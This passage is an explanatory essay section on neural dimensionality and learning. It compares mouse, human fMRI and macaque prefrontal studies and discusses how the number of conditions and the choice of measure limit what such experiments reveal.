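Results from the mouse cortex are harder to reconcile with the idea that learning one task reduces dimensions. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions, recorded while mice performed a decision-making task. In every region, a linear readout could separate nearly all the groupings.

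That measure counts separable groupings, whereas Wójcik and colleagues averaged the readout's accuracy, and the two can disagree. Suppose two colours shift the activity by 1 in opposite directions, and the noise along that line has a standard deviation of 1. A readout then gets the colour right 84 per cent of the time. If learning shrinks the shift to 0.1, the accuracy drops to 54 per cent. With enough trials, 54 per cent is reliably better than chance, so colour could still count as separable after losing most of its signal. The mouse result therefore rules out a complete loss of these dimensions, but many of them could still have weakened during training.

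### Learning that adds dimensions

Some kinds of learning seem to add dimensions. In *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations of neural activity* (2018), Tang, Mattar and colleagues taught 20 people the values of twelve abstract shapes, from 1 to 12 dollars, over four days. They then used fMRI responses from across the brain to measure how well a linear readout could separate arbitrary groups of shapes. People who had learned faster on the first day had more separable responses on the last day, with a correlation of 0.56 across the 19 people in the analysis.

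A brain that represented only value would place the shapes along a line. A readout could then separate low-value shapes from high-value ones, but it could not separate the lowest and highest from those in between. The fast learners' responses may have had more dimensions than that, or they may just have been clearer, since a clearer signal makes every grouping easier to separate. Better scans are an unlikely explanation, because the fast learners showed no such advantage when they judged the shapes' size instead of their value. But a stronger signal for value alone could still explain part of the correlation.

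The task also required finer distinctions than the exclusive-or rule did. The shapes' values were unrelated to their appearance, so people had to learn twelve separate associations. Under neural collapse, a network that learned to name twelve shapes would end up with eleven-dimensional representations, even though it had learned only one task.

Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, separated the number of things learned from the kind of task. Two macaques chose between two pictures, shown on the left and right. In some blocks of 80 trials, one picture was rewarded more often than the other, wherever it appeared. In other blocks, one side was rewarded more often, whichever picture was there. Every block used new pictures, but the two sides were always the same. The team recorded between 585 and 1,026 prefrontal neurons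 at a time.

For each block, Bartolo and colleagues calculated how average activity differed between the two choices. Covering 80 per cent of the variance in these differences took 20 dimensions for choices between pictures and 14 for choices between sides. One dimension would have been enough if the difference had pointed in the same direction in every block. The number of dimensions also grew faster for pictures as more blocks were included. The team concludes that learning about each new pair of pictures pushes activity in a new direction, whereas learning about left and right largely reuses old ones.

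Most of the difference between the two kinds of block came from the first principal component. When the team removed that component, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

This growth across blocks may be an early stage of the process Wójcik and colleagues observed. When they introduced pink and khaki, the neurons at first represented the new colours separately from the old ones, and the two codes took weeks of training to align. A block of 80 trials might end long before the codes could align. There was also less for a shared code to capture with the pictures, because a new pair had no fixed relationship to earlier pairs, whereas the new colours followed the same rule as the old ones.

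### Few conditions, few dimensions

In all of these experiments, the number of conditions limits how many dimensions can be detected, regardless of how many the brain uses. With eight conditions, an experimenter can detect at most seven dimensions, however many neurons they record. The natural-image studies of visual cortex found thousands of dimensions partly because they used thousands of photographs.

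Gao and Ganguli (2015) generalized this argument in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. Neural activity usually changes smoothly, so similar movements or neighbouring moments produce similar patterns. If activity takes about a tenth of a second to change substantially, a one-second trial can contain only about ten distinct patterns, and eight conditions can contain only about 80. If a recording's dimensionality is close to this limit, the task was too simple to reveal how many dimensions the brain could use. Tang and colleagues say that recordings are often low-dimensional for this reason.

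The retina is the part of the visual system that researchers understand best, and *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) argues that no small set of hidden variables could summarise its output. The human retina has about a million output neurons, and they carry different signals. Anyone who had tested it only with stimuli that varied in two or three ways might have concluded that a few variables were enough. Meister finds it implausible that the prefrontal cortex would use a billion neurons to represent three variables.

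The same limit complicates claims that the brain adapts its dimensions to a task. *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations in human lateral prefrontal cortex* compared a "flat" task with a hierarchical one. In the paper's published review, a reviewer asks whether the central hypothesis could have been wrong, and argues that the flat task would always have the higher dimensionality. If a task can only be solved with a certain number of dimensions, we should expect to find them in any brain that solves it.

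The ceiling can't explain the main result of Wójcik and colleagues, because the conditions were the same before and after learning, but it does limit what the result means. During the task, the monkeys' neurons came to distinguish less between a few colours and shapes. It is unknown whether the same neurons also lost distinctions between faces, tools or places, since the monkeys saw none of these. A direct test would be to show the monkeys thousands of varied photographs before and after they learned the rule. Similarly, "near-maximal" dimensionality in the mouse survey means close to the maximum for the few variables in one task, which is far below what natural images could reveal.

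### Why do the studies disagree?

Wójcik and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to training. Their monkeys were given the complete task on the first day, and the same information stayed irrelevant throughout. In many earlier studies, animals learned a task in parts or switched between blocks with different demands, so information that was irrelevant in one block might matter in the next. This description fits the monkeys studied by Bernardi and colleagues, and those studied by Rigotti and colleagues, which alternated between recognition and recall.

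However, training history can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged trees also switched between tasks, and their frontal and parietal regions still suppressed the irrelevant feature. A proper test would train comparable animals on the same stimuli, with one rule in one group and several in another, and none of these studies did this.

Differences between measures probably matter more than researchers tend to acknowledge. Rigotti and colleagues and the mouse survey both reported nearly maximal dimensionality by counting the groupings that a readout can separate, and in that count a weak signal can matter as much as a strong one. The decline that Wójcik and colleagues found is in average accuracy and the share of variance, which both depend on signal strength. Learning could weaken irrelevant signals without removing them, as in the ten-feature network without weight decay,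 in which case both kinds of result would be correct.

The choice of brain area matters most for the comparison with vision networks. The clearest evidence that learning one task reduces dimensions comes from the prefrontal cortex, which resembles a network's last layers more than its early ones. In the tree experiment, the early visual cortex kept a feature that the frontal areas suppressed. Researchers most often compare vision networks with higher visual areas such as the inferotemporal cortex, which lie between the early visual cortex and the frontal areas. Wójcik and colleagues also had electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex of both monkeys while the animals learned the rule, but their paper leaves out those recordings.
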